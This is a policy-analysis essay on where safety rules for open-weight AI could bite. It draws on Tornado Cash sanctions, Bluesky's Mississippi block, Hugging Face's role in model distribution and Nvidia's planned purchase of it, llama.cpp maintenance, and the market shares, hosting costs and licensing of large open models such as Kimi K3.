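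Some of this is due to the baselines. Brownworth and colleagues compare averages, and their average for the earlier period starts in January 2020, when the pools were still filling. However, the count of deposits and withdrawals that Cristodaro and colleagues publish is hard to reconcile with their own account. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each pool and multiplying by the pool's deposit size gives about 148,000 ETH still there in June 2025. That looks more like a partial recovery than a steady decline. Some large depositors may have left their money in the pools.

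It is also unclear what the launderers did or how much activity moved elsewhere, because Cristodaro and colleagues did not count copies of the program on other contracts and could not see private transfers between blockchains. People with nothing to launder are the most likely to obey a sanctions order. On the other hand, someone hiding a large stolen sum needs many other depositors to blend in with, and the pools for the largest deposits emptied fastest.

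Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, which had made it so hard to stop, also led to the end of the sanctions. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury could not block these contracts as property, since nobody owned them or could keep others from using them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no rebound in activity over the next three months.

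Ethereum's filters have had few transactions to block since then. *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) notes that Tornado Cash was the only sanctioned service in active use. It also describes an upgrade, planned for the second half of 2026, that makes relays unnecessary. Builders will still decide what goes into a block. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a stronger remedy, a rule under which the network would reject blocks if builders kept excluding a transaction.

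### Who runs Mastodon and Bluesky?

Mastodon, a social network for short posts, works much like email. Anyone can install the software on a server and let people open accounts there. If Ana has an account on one server and Ben follows her from another, Ana's server sends Ben's a copy of each of her posts. The servers use a shared standard called ActivityPub, which also connects them to other services in a wider network called the Fediverse. Each server's operator sets its rules and can close accounts on it, but has no power over accounts on other servers.

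*Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) studied Mastodon over 15 months and 67 million posts, and identified pressures that pull the network back towards a few servers. In *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, Xavier (2024) examined how users were spread across servers and compared the Fediverse with email and the web. Xavier expects the Fediverse to have serious trouble keeping its promises of decentralisation.

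Bluesky began in 2019 as a Twitter-funded project to develop an open standard for social media, and only later became a separate company with its own app. Its standard, the AT Protocol, divides the work of a social network into parts that different people can run. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes the main parts:

- A personal data server holds a user's account, posts and likes. Each user has exactly one.
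- A relay collects new posts from all the data servers into one public stream, called the Firehose.
- An app view is the service behind an app. It turns the stream into threads, profiles and search results.
- Labelers attach warnings to posts or accounts, and feed generators choose which posts to show.

These parts need very different amounts of resources. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that a data server for a few people needs only a little storage, while a relay needs substantial computing resources because it must crawl the entire network. Feeds take few resources to create, and *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) found 97,719 of them in January 2026.

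The same study found 33.2 million accounts on 146 known data servers, out of roughly 40 million in Bluesky's public statistics. Some of these servers share an operator, because the company runs the default data servers as well as the default relay, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). TechCrunch's *Mississippi's age assurance law puts decentralized social networks to the test* reported that most users still relied on the company's infrastructure in August 2025. The company stores most users' data, although they can choose from tens of thousands of feeds.

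Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped write ActivityPub, thinks Bluesky's design encourages this. In *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024), she praises the people who built Bluesky and recommends it to anyone who wants to replace Twitter. But she argues that it is not meaningfully decentralised, and not federated in the sense that earlier social networks used the word.

The argument rests on a difference in architecture. Mastodon uses what Lemmer-Webber calls message passing, in which a server receives only the messages from accounts its users follow. Bluesky uses a "shared heap", in which anyone who wants to run the whole service has to hold a copy of everything. A full copy already took more than five terabytes in 2024, according to Willison's summary in *22nd November 2024*. The shared heap lets Bluesky's users search the whole network, which a Mastodon server can't offer because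 it never receives most of the posts.

In *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold welcomed the essay but disputed parts of its analysis. He accepted the image of the shared heap and described apps as different views of the same public data. He also agreed that "federation" was not the best word for Bluesky to emphasise in future, though he did not think it had been misleading.

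They agree on most of how the system works and differ mainly over what to call it. For a safety rule, it matters more whether a user the company turns away can still reach the network. Mississippi tested that nine months later.

### The Mississippi block

A Mississippi law, House Bill 1126, requires social networks to verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per user. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to suspend it while a lawsuit continued. Bluesky said its small team lacked the resources to build the required systems, and on 22 August it began blocking internet addresses in the state.

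Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains that the decision to block access in Mississippi applied only to the Bluesky app and that other services on the AT Protocol could choose differently. Some did, and users in Mississippi told TechCrunch they could still get in through other apps, including Graysky, Skeets and Flashes. Blacksky, a community that had set up its own data server, also responded differently from Bluesky, according to thenexus.today's *Mississippi, Bluesky, Blacksky, the ATmosphere, Mastodon, and the Fediverse*.

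Users could also disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Four of the six users interviewed for Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults* did this. A fifth could reach Bluesky on mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, and posted less than before. One user went back to scrolling on Twitter while looking for a way around the block. All six were keen users, and people who gave up are harder to find and interview.

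The block lasted until 8 December 2025, when Bluesky readmitted adults who proved their age with an identity document, a payment card or part of their social security number. It still refused to build the system for tracking minors that the law requires. At that time, Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X, all much larger than Bluesky, continued to operate in the state and had not announced any age checks to comply with the law.

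Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, saw the block as an argument for Mastodon, where nobody could shut Mississippi out of the whole network. Mike Masnick, a member of Bluesky's board, asked why the fines would not also apply to individual Mastodon servers, including mastodon.social, which Rochko ran. TechCrunch reported the exchange in *Mastodon says it doesn’t ‘have the means’ to comply with age verification laws*. Both have a point, since a state could fine the operator of a large server but would have to deal with the others one by one.

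Bluesky also didn't try to block Mississippi users from its data servers, which still held the accounts of most people who had switched to another app. Users could get round the block on the app by using other apps, but we can't tell from this case whether many could have got round a block on their data.

### When inconvenience is enough

Most of the refusals in these two cases delayed a determined user by between twenty seconds and the time it takes to install a VPN. Refusals rarely prevented the activity outright, and when they did, one operator had exclusive control of the asset or service. Circle could freeze USDC because no one else could move those tokens. Blender.io, another service that hid the trail of payments, ran on Bitcoin and depended on its operators. OFAC sanctioned it in May 2022, and Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions with it afterwards. They think this was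 probably because its website was removed.

The fall in Tornado Cash's use shows that inconvenience can still change what most people do, but inconvenience was not the only cause. The sanctions threatened users as well as companies, whereas Mississippi's law penalized the platforms and gave users little reason to worry about finding another way in. A safety rule that binds only model hubs and hosts would resemble Mississippi's law in this respect.

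Tornado Cash also depended on having many users, which a small AI model on someone's own computer does not. The largest models do depend on it somewhat, because a host has to keep expensive machines busy and may drop a model that few customers want.

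## How much of open AI passes through one model hub?

The best counts of open-weight models come from the records of one model hub, Hugging Face. Over six years of these records, model development spread from three US companies to thousands of hobbyists, then began to concentrate again around a few Chinese labs. Old and new developers alike published on Hugging Face. A safety rule for model hubs could therefore start with one company, while a rule for developers would have to cover a changing group in many countries. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

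### Who makes the models that people download?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of model downloads, drawn from Hugging Face's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face. The record covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It leaves out about a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each, which together made up 2.4% of the total.

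In the early years, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Most of the popular models converted text or images into numbers that other software could search or sort, rather than generating text or images themselves. That changed in late 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights. Thousands of people made adapters for it that imitated artistic styles, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

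Since late 2024, a few developers' share of downloads has been rising again. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14%.

The largest publisher that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It quantises other developers' models and repackages them for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models at home. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for more than 22% of downloads. These groups have some influence of their own because they choose which models ordinary users can get ready-made.

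*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a much larger Chinese lead. It tracked about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026, excluding image generators and models that only sort or search. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

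| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models counted | 851,000 of every kind | About 1,500 language models |
| Downloads behind the shares below | Year to August 2025, new models only | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| China | 17.1% | 56% |
| United States | 15.8% | 35% |
| Individuals and online groups | 57.6% | Not counted |
| Largest publisher | lmstudio-community, 16.4% | Alibaba (Qwen), 46% |
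| HHI for publishers | 460 to 570 | At least 2,600 |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. In Longpre and colleagues' count, the ten largest publishers contribute about 460 points to the index, and the rest could add at most about 100. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen and Llama alone contribute 46² + 23², or about 2,600.

Whether the industry looks crowded or highly concentrated depends on whether a hobbyist's watercolour-style adapters count as competitors to Qwen. Lambert and Brand's count is more useful for a rule about capable language models, while Longpre and colleagues' count better shows who makes the tools for altering images, which come largely from individuals.

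### What does a download measure?

Hugging Face's public download counts include any request to the servers that hold a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Software companies test their products automatically, often many times a day, and each test may download a model again. The tests for vLLM, for example, keep downloading OPT-125M, a small older model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For market shares, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. Even so, two of the ten most downloaded "models" in their record are named "misc" and "dependencies", so they are probably bundles of files that other programs need.

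Download totals also favour small models, which more people can run and more programs test. In February 2026, six Qwen models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had about as many downloads as all the models of six rival developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek had the largest share of downloads, at 47%. Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size and age. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. American developers look less marginal on this measure than in the totals.

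Download counts can also understate use, because a host can download a model once and run it for a million customers. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January, it produced 27.2% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on the model router OpenRouter, but its downloads had not risen comparably.

Downloads are a reasonable guide to which models people want to run or build on, but a poor guide to how much they use them. They reveal even less about misuse, since someone who means harm needs only one download. Longpre and colleagues' record also covers only models that were still public when they collected the data, so it omits any dangerous model that Hugging Face or the developer had already deleted.

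### How large are the alternatives?

Neither study can show Hugging Face's share of all downloads, because both counted only downloads from Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the hub has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and that over 200,000 companies use it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was announcing the purchase and may have had an incentive to emphasize the hub's size, but his model count is consistent with the 2 million models that Longpre and colleagues reported in 2025.

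The nearest equivalent to Hugging Face is ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba. Lambert and Brand say it may carry meaningful traffic, but they have no figures for it. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own registry of selected models. GitHub hosts llama.cpp and much of the other software that models need, but it suits code better than files of many gigabytes.

People can also share files directly, through their own websites or torrents (which let users download from one another) or on a drive. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Nobody keeps a central record of such transfers.

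Even on a cautious guess, hubs are far more concentrated than publishers. If Hugging Face handled only 60% of downloads, the HHI for hubs would be at least 3,600 (60²). But as the Depot example showed, even a tiny rival can weaken a safety rule if it holds a copy of the deleted file.

### Why home users still go through the hub

A model on someone's own computer ought to be the hardest kind for a company to control. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, the most widely used local runtime, in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on people's own computers. Meta's own software was written for users with a powerful Nvidia graphics card, which cost $1,599 or more at the time.

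Gerganov exploited the fact that a model rereads its weights from memory for every token it produces. On a home computer, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so an ordinary processor is fast enough if the weights are small enough. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Ollama and LM Studio both use Gerganov's llama.cpp to run models.

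In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) investigated who built it. They collected 7,681 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project accepted) from March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program affected and inferred contributors' employers from project membership, email addresses and online profiles. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the first few quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took on more of the work. The falling share doesn't mean that fewer volunteers took part, because the whole project grew. A one-line correction and a month's work also count the same in these percentages.

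Model developers did very little of the work to make their own models run. Lee and colleagues examined 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each. The median developer made none of the changes to its own family, and developers made only 6.7% of them overall. The core team made 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation made 30.2%. Only seven companies contributed at all, and Alibaba was not one of them, although its Qwen models lead the download counts.

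Lee and colleagues contrast this median of zero with a median of 40 for hardware vendors. That comparison is misleading, because the 40 counts all changes to the code for a type of chip, including those by people who don't work for the vendor. Counted the same way, the median for a model family is 5. The code for Nvidia's chips received about 800 changes, the most of any, but the core team and others outside Nvidia wrote most of them.

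Nvidia put more effort into llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, a standard that works with graphics chips from many companies. By 2026 its engineers were making about half of the changes to that code. One change added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version that works on all companies' chips could follow.

In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face. Their company, ggml.ai, had received money from two investors, but this could not support the project indefinitely. Hugging Face offered long-term funding and kept the software open source under its existing MIT licence.

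By then, running a new model at home already involved Hugging Face at most steps:

1. The developer publishes the weights on Hugging Face, arranged according to the conventions of the company's own software library.
2. Someone runs a conversion script that comes with llama.cpp. It reads those conventions and produces a file in a format called GGUF, which holds the weights and the information needed to run them.
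3. That person, often a repackager such as lmstudio-community, quantises the model and uploads the new file to Hugging Face.
4. The home user gives llama.cpp the name of the model. The program downloads the file from Hugging Face and runs it.

Hugging Face's engineers contributed both the conversion script and the download feature. A developer could publish elsewhere or arrange the files differently, but its users would have more work, and many would choose another model. Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is close to becoming a point everyone has to pass through.

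Hugging Face's hub is the easiest route to an open model, but its power over someone who already has the file is limited. Llama.cpp can run a GGUF file without an internet connection, wherever the file came from. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice. If Hugging Face made llama.cpp refuse certain models, a programmer could remove the check and share the altered version.

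Keeping a breakaway version up to date would be harder. Llama.cpp gained support for nine new Chinese models in the last three months of 2025, and Hugging Face now employs the people who do about a third of this work. A breakaway version could run today's models for as long as suitable computers were available, but it might soon fall behind on new ones. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this kind of maintenance, which would make an independent version more realistic.

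### What Nvidia has agreed to buy

Lee and colleagues, who finished their study before the sale, attributed much of Hugging Face's strength to its neutrality. Its investors included the rival chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as Google and Amazon. Because none of them controlled it, they could all treat it as neutral. Hugging Face had also turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid having one dominant investor.

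On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy all of Hugging Face. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached him about the company's future.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that users could still choose their own software, cloud companies, hosts and chips. He also promised that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build or deploy a model through the site. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these commitments, notes that this last promise comes only from Huang, while the others also appear in Nvidia's filing to the US securities regulator.

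He made no promise about the order of search results or which version of a model the site would offer first. Nvidia could therefore keep every commitment and still steer users towards its own products. 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, suggests Nvidia could do so with subsidised computing power or better documentation. The article also reports that The Register, a technology news site, wants regulators to block the deal.

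Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. The department declined to comment, and the inquiry may lead to nothing.

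As of 4 December 2026 the sale had not closed, but Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Huang had left the post of chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. While he was away, Delangue restated Hugging Face's commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang's brief absence was a reminder that an executive's promise may not outlast their time in the job.

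The sale would give Nvidia both the main hub and the employer of the core team behind llama.cpp, software that helps people run models on chips from AMD, Apple and Huawei. Competition officials have reason to examine that combination.

For safety, it matters more that Nvidia would decide which models the hub removes. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep popular ones available. It also lists government restrictions on open models as a risk to its business, according to an automated summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). On the other hand, Nvidia has far more money and staff than Hugging Face, and Huang mentioned safety among the things it could help improve. It is hard to predict which of these will matter more before the sale has gone through.

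### Is Hugging Face a chokepoint?

A large share of open-weight AI activity almost certainly goes through Hugging Face, though the exact share is unknown. Developers in China, the United States and Europe all publish there, and the most popular local runtime downloads from it by default.

The hub can see much less than a host can. Its logs record file requests and distinguish between users, which allowed Longpre and colleagues to count one download per user per day. Some models, including Meta's Llama series, are "gated", meaning that users must first accept conditions or provide information about themselves, but these account for only a few per cent of downloads. Like any hub, it has no information about what happens after a download or about people who get a copy from somebody else.

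Hugging Face can act on what it sees by deleting a model or restricting access to it. It can also make the model less prominent in search results, which would reduce its use without banning it.

The hub's greatest weakness as a point of control is that it is easy to bypass. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were for models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In 4-bit form, each of these models takes up less than 5 gigabytes, so anyone who has kept a copy can easily post it elsewhere. The largest models are harder to share. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes and would take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, but anyone who can afford the twenty or so chips needed to run it could wait that long or pay for a faster connection.

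Publishers depend on the hub more than downloaders do, because a small site cannot match the audience that Hugging Face's search results, popularity rankings and automatic downloads provide. As Google does with bulk email senders, Hugging Face could set conditions for publishers, such as providing a verified contact or safety test results. Repackagers would be a practical place to start because three groups of them handle more than a fifth of recent downloads, though these groups have little reason to break the rules. Someone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed could refuse the conditions and move to another site, losing mostly the people who had come across the model by chance.

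## Who runs large open models for everyone else?

A small model can spread from a single saved copy, but most people who download Kimi K3 can't use it, so nearly all of its users go through a host. More than thirty hosts compete on the router OpenRouter, where the six largest handled about half the traffic in late November 2026. Moonshot AI has used K3's licence to regain some control over hosts, which also gives governments more control over Moonshot.

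### What it takes to run Kimi K3

At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory, slightly less than the published files take up. Holding those files takes about twenty Nvidia H100s, which would fill most of three typical eight-chip servers, with a fast connection between them. Three servers leave about 360 gigabytes free, but they must also hold a record of every conversation in memory, and each record grows as the conversation does. K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot published in November, can take in about a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

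K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component chooses which blocks of weights, or "experts", to use for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts and the chips must be able to reach them all quickly.

Hobbyists have found a way around this, though it is slow. Willison describes a report of someone running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a MacBook Pro with 96 gigabytes of memory. Most of the weights stayed on disk, and the software loaded the experts needed for each token.

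The weights K3.1 Pro uses for one token take up about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A laptop that read all of them from a disk at 7 gigabytes a second would take more than seven seconds per token, or about two hours for a 1,000-token answer. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up. Someone with a single dangerous question might accept the wait, but an automated agent working through a million tokens at seven seconds each would need almost three months. A model's size therefore protects better against long automated tasks, such as breaking into a network, than against one harmful answer.

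Many models are too large for a laptop but small enough to run outside a data centre. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion. By 2 September 2026, eight days after the release, people had downloaded the larger model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. One publisher's compressed versions for local runtimes had another 74,544 downloads. Even at 4 bits per weight, Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, so many of the people who downloaded it probably used a workstation or rented a server.

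### Why a busy host is cheaper

A host's chips, like those in a home computer, usually spend longer reading the weights for each token than doing the arithmetic. But once a chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to many customers' requests with little extra time. Hosts therefore process requests in groups, which is called batching.

Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model only when it serves many customers at once. For a single customer of K3.1 Pro, the chips read about 52 gigabytes of weights per token. If 200 customers ask about different things, their next tokens together may need nearly all the experts, so the chips read the full 1,400 gigabytes once for the whole batch. That is 7 gigabytes per customer, about a seventh of what one customer needs alone. With only 20 customers, there might be hardly any reduction, because each would need mostly different experts.

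Suppose a host rents 24 chips for $2.50 an hour each, or $60 an hour in total:

- One customer who receives 50 tokens a second gets 180,000 tokens an hour. Each million costs the host $333.
- Two hundred customers who each receive 40 tokens a second get 28.8 million tokens an hour. Each million costs the host about $2.

Batching customers' requests reduces cost by much more than it reduces reading from memory, because chips that serve a single customer spend most of their time waiting for results from one another. But batching slightly slows each customer's answers, and long conversations eventually fill the memory.

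When K3's weights came out, most hosts charged $15 per million output tokens, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. At that price, the imaginary host needs to sell 4 million tokens an hour to pay its rent, which takes about 28 customers using it constantly. It earns a little more from the text customers send in, for which most hosts charged $3 per million tokens. Input costs less to process because the chips can handle a whole passage at once, but they have to produce an answer one token at a time.

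These costs give people a strong reason to use a host instead of their own machines, but much less reason to all use the same host, because a few hundred simultaneous customers are enough to keep the chips busy. A bigger host may get a discount on chips and can spread its engineers' salaries over more sales, but there is still room for many competitors.

A complete copy of K3 with its safeguards removed would tie up 24 chips, so a host would need a steady stream of customers for that copy alone. But if the change came as an adapter, a host could load it on top of the ordinary K3 it already runs, at far lower cost.

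Hosting costs may also help explain why many developers who try open models don't build products on them. A survey of more than 950 developers for Mozilla found that 79% used open models but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed missing infrastructure as well as model quality.

### How much do the largest hosts handle?

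Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) ranks the hosts on OpenRouter by the number of tokens they process. On 27 November 2026, the top six hosts had 51% of the tokens: DeepSeek had 16.7%, Tencent 12.5%, DeepInfra 7.8%, Wafer 5.3%, OpenAI 4.9% and the sixth host 3.8%. Nine more hosts had between 1.7% and 2.7% each. The other 31.9% went to hosts with no more than 1.7% each, so there were at least 19 of them.

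The Herfindahl-Hirschman index follows from these shares:

- The six largest hosts contribute 16.7² + 12.5² + 7.8² + 5.3² + 4.9² + 3.8², or about 563 points.
- The next nine contribute about 33.
- The rest contribute at most 54, which would require every one of them to be as large as the fifteenth.

The total is between about 596 and 650. US competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated when the total reaches about 1,000, so by this measure hosting is competitive.

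A count from one week earlier would have given the opposite impression. In the seven days before the snapshot, Tencent's share fell from 46.6% to 12.5%, while DeepSeek's rose from 3.3% to 16.7%. Tencent's earlier share alone gives an index above 2,100.

Roughly three-quarters of the traffic Tencent lost left OpenRouter altogether rather than moving to other hosts. Tencent's volume fell from about 24 trillion tokens a day to 4.6 trillion, while the router's total fell from about 52 trillion to 37 trillion. The end of a free offer or the departure of one very large customer could have caused this, but Vantage does not give a reason. Some changes are so abrupt that they may partly reflect gaps in the data; one host, AtlasCloud, lost all its traffic in a week.

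The snapshot also includes closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which spread the traffic over more companies. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data at another date, found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens from models whose status was known. If the same was true on 27 November, and the four largest hosts ran only open-weight models, they handled about 24%, 18%, 11% and 8% of open-weight traffic. Those four shares alone would contribute about 1,100 points, enough to make the market moderately concentrated.

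OpenAI is ahead of DeepSeek on OpenRouter when measured by spending rather than tokens. Vantage estimates that customers spent about $4 per million tokens on OpenAI's models and about $0.16 on DeepSeek's, so OpenAI earned nearly seven times as much from about a quarter as many tokens.

| What is counted on OpenRouter | Date in 2026 | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all models | 27 November | 596 to 650 |
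| Tokens, all models | 20 November | More than 2,100 |
| Tokens, open-weight models only (rough estimate) | 27 November | At least 1,100 |
| Estimated spending, all models | 27 November | About 1,320 |

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a report for the research company Sacra, Asplund estimated its volume in the summer of 2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or 8 trillion a day. That is less than a quarter of the daily total that Vantage's November figures imply, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from growth and how much from differences in counting. Neither figure includes companies that buy K3 directly from Amazon.

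The router's customers tend to be developers who compare prices and switch models often, as Tunguz points out, and their use jumps whenever a new model comes out. Some try models without knowing who made them. For example, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A person looking for a host that will tolerate misuse is probably more like these developers, who can move their work in an afternoon, than like a bank with a two-year cloud contract.

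OpenRouter can refuse to connect a customer to any of these hosts, but the customer can open an account with a host directly. Its fee of about 5% gives a rough idea of how much its convenience is worth to customers.

### Developers are hosts too

At least eight of the fifteen largest hosts on OpenRouter also train their own models. DeepSeek and Tencent lead the list, with Nvidia, Cohere, MiniMax, Meta, Baidu and OpenAI further down. A developer that has published its weights can still monitor the people who use its own service and refuse to serve them. DeepSeek's own service handled a sixth of all OpenRouter traffic on 27 November.

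Developers can also run a model exclusively before releasing its weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have corrected or withdrawn the model as easily as OpenAI did with its faulty version of GPT-4o.

Few developers have enough chips to serve everyone who wants a popular model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights let Moonshot draw on chips that other companies had already paid for. Moonshot would therefore give up a lot of computing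 capacity if it turned away many of the companies that host its model.

### Who owns the machines?

Some hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run models on their own machines. Others rent machines from a cloud company, which could cut them off by ending the lease. If twenty small hosts rented from the same two clouds, counting hosts would understate how concentrated the market is. There is little public evidence on how often small hosts rent from the same clouds.

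One reported case shows that the dependence can matter even for a very large company. According to a TechNode headline of 5 November 2026, Oracle cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under pressure from the US government. Tencent's traffic on OpenRouter collapsed later that month, but Vantage's figures don't connect the two events.

Hosts may also have more alternatives to Nvidia's chips than before. Huawei announced that two of its systems, the Atlas A3 and the Ascend 950, could run K3.1 Pro with widely used open-source software. A cloud company could therefore offer the model without American chips, if it could get enough of Huawei's.

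A cloud company knows much less than a host about how people use a model. If it rents out a bare machine, it knows who pays and how heavily the chips are used, but it doesn't normally read the data its customer's software processes.

This also gives a determined user a way to avoid hosts without buying $500,000 of chips. At the assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost $240 for four hours. The user would need a cloud company willing to rent out three servers and the skill to set up K3 across them. This would be very expensive per token. For someone with one harmful project in mind, a few hundred dollars might not be much of an obstacle, but the setup could well be one.

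### How Moonshot's licence brings hosts back under contract

Mozilla reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Hosts keep much of that revenue, even though the developers paid for training. Moonshot is trying to get some of that money back through its licence for K3.

Moonshot's earlier K2 licence, from July 2025, was the permissive MIT licence plus a requirement that the largest commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". GLM-5.3-Flash, a current rival, has a plain MIT licence, so any host can offer it without contacting Z.ai.

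K3's licence keeps the rule about displaying the name and also requires a separate agreement from hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Moonshot AI counts a company as a host if it runs or fine-tunes the model for customers who have meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The requirement also covers modified versions, so a host cannot avoid it by fine-tuning K3 slightly and selling the result under another name.

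Internal use is exempt, whatever the size of the company. A car maker could run K3 for its own engineers without asking Moonshot, as long as outsiders had no access to the model or its output. Customers of a Moonshot-certified host are also exempt.

The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company below the threshold could probably afford the hardware, although a commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page argued that none could. At the rent assumed above, 24 chips cost about $526,000 a year, which a start-up with investors could pay. At $15 per million output tokens, the start-up could sell more than a trillion tokens a year before it needed an agreement.

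The same commenter blamed the licence for hosts charging nearly identical prices for K3. But on the first day, hosts may have had no reason to undercut Moonshot, because it was short of chips. In the longer run, the licence could well keep prices up, because a host that shares revenue with Moonshot has less room for discounts.

That share may be large. In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). It had already signed agreements with some smaller cloud companies. If the imaginary host paid 30% of its $15, it would need about 40 constant customers instead of 28 to cover its rent.

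Moonshot's agreement with Amazon took effect in September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business news report, says that K3 became available on Amazon's Bedrock service and that Amazon would pay Moonshot based on how much customers used the model. Alibaba's cloud business made a similar arrangement. Reuters reported that Alibaba was also seeking revenue-sharing deals for its own new open model.

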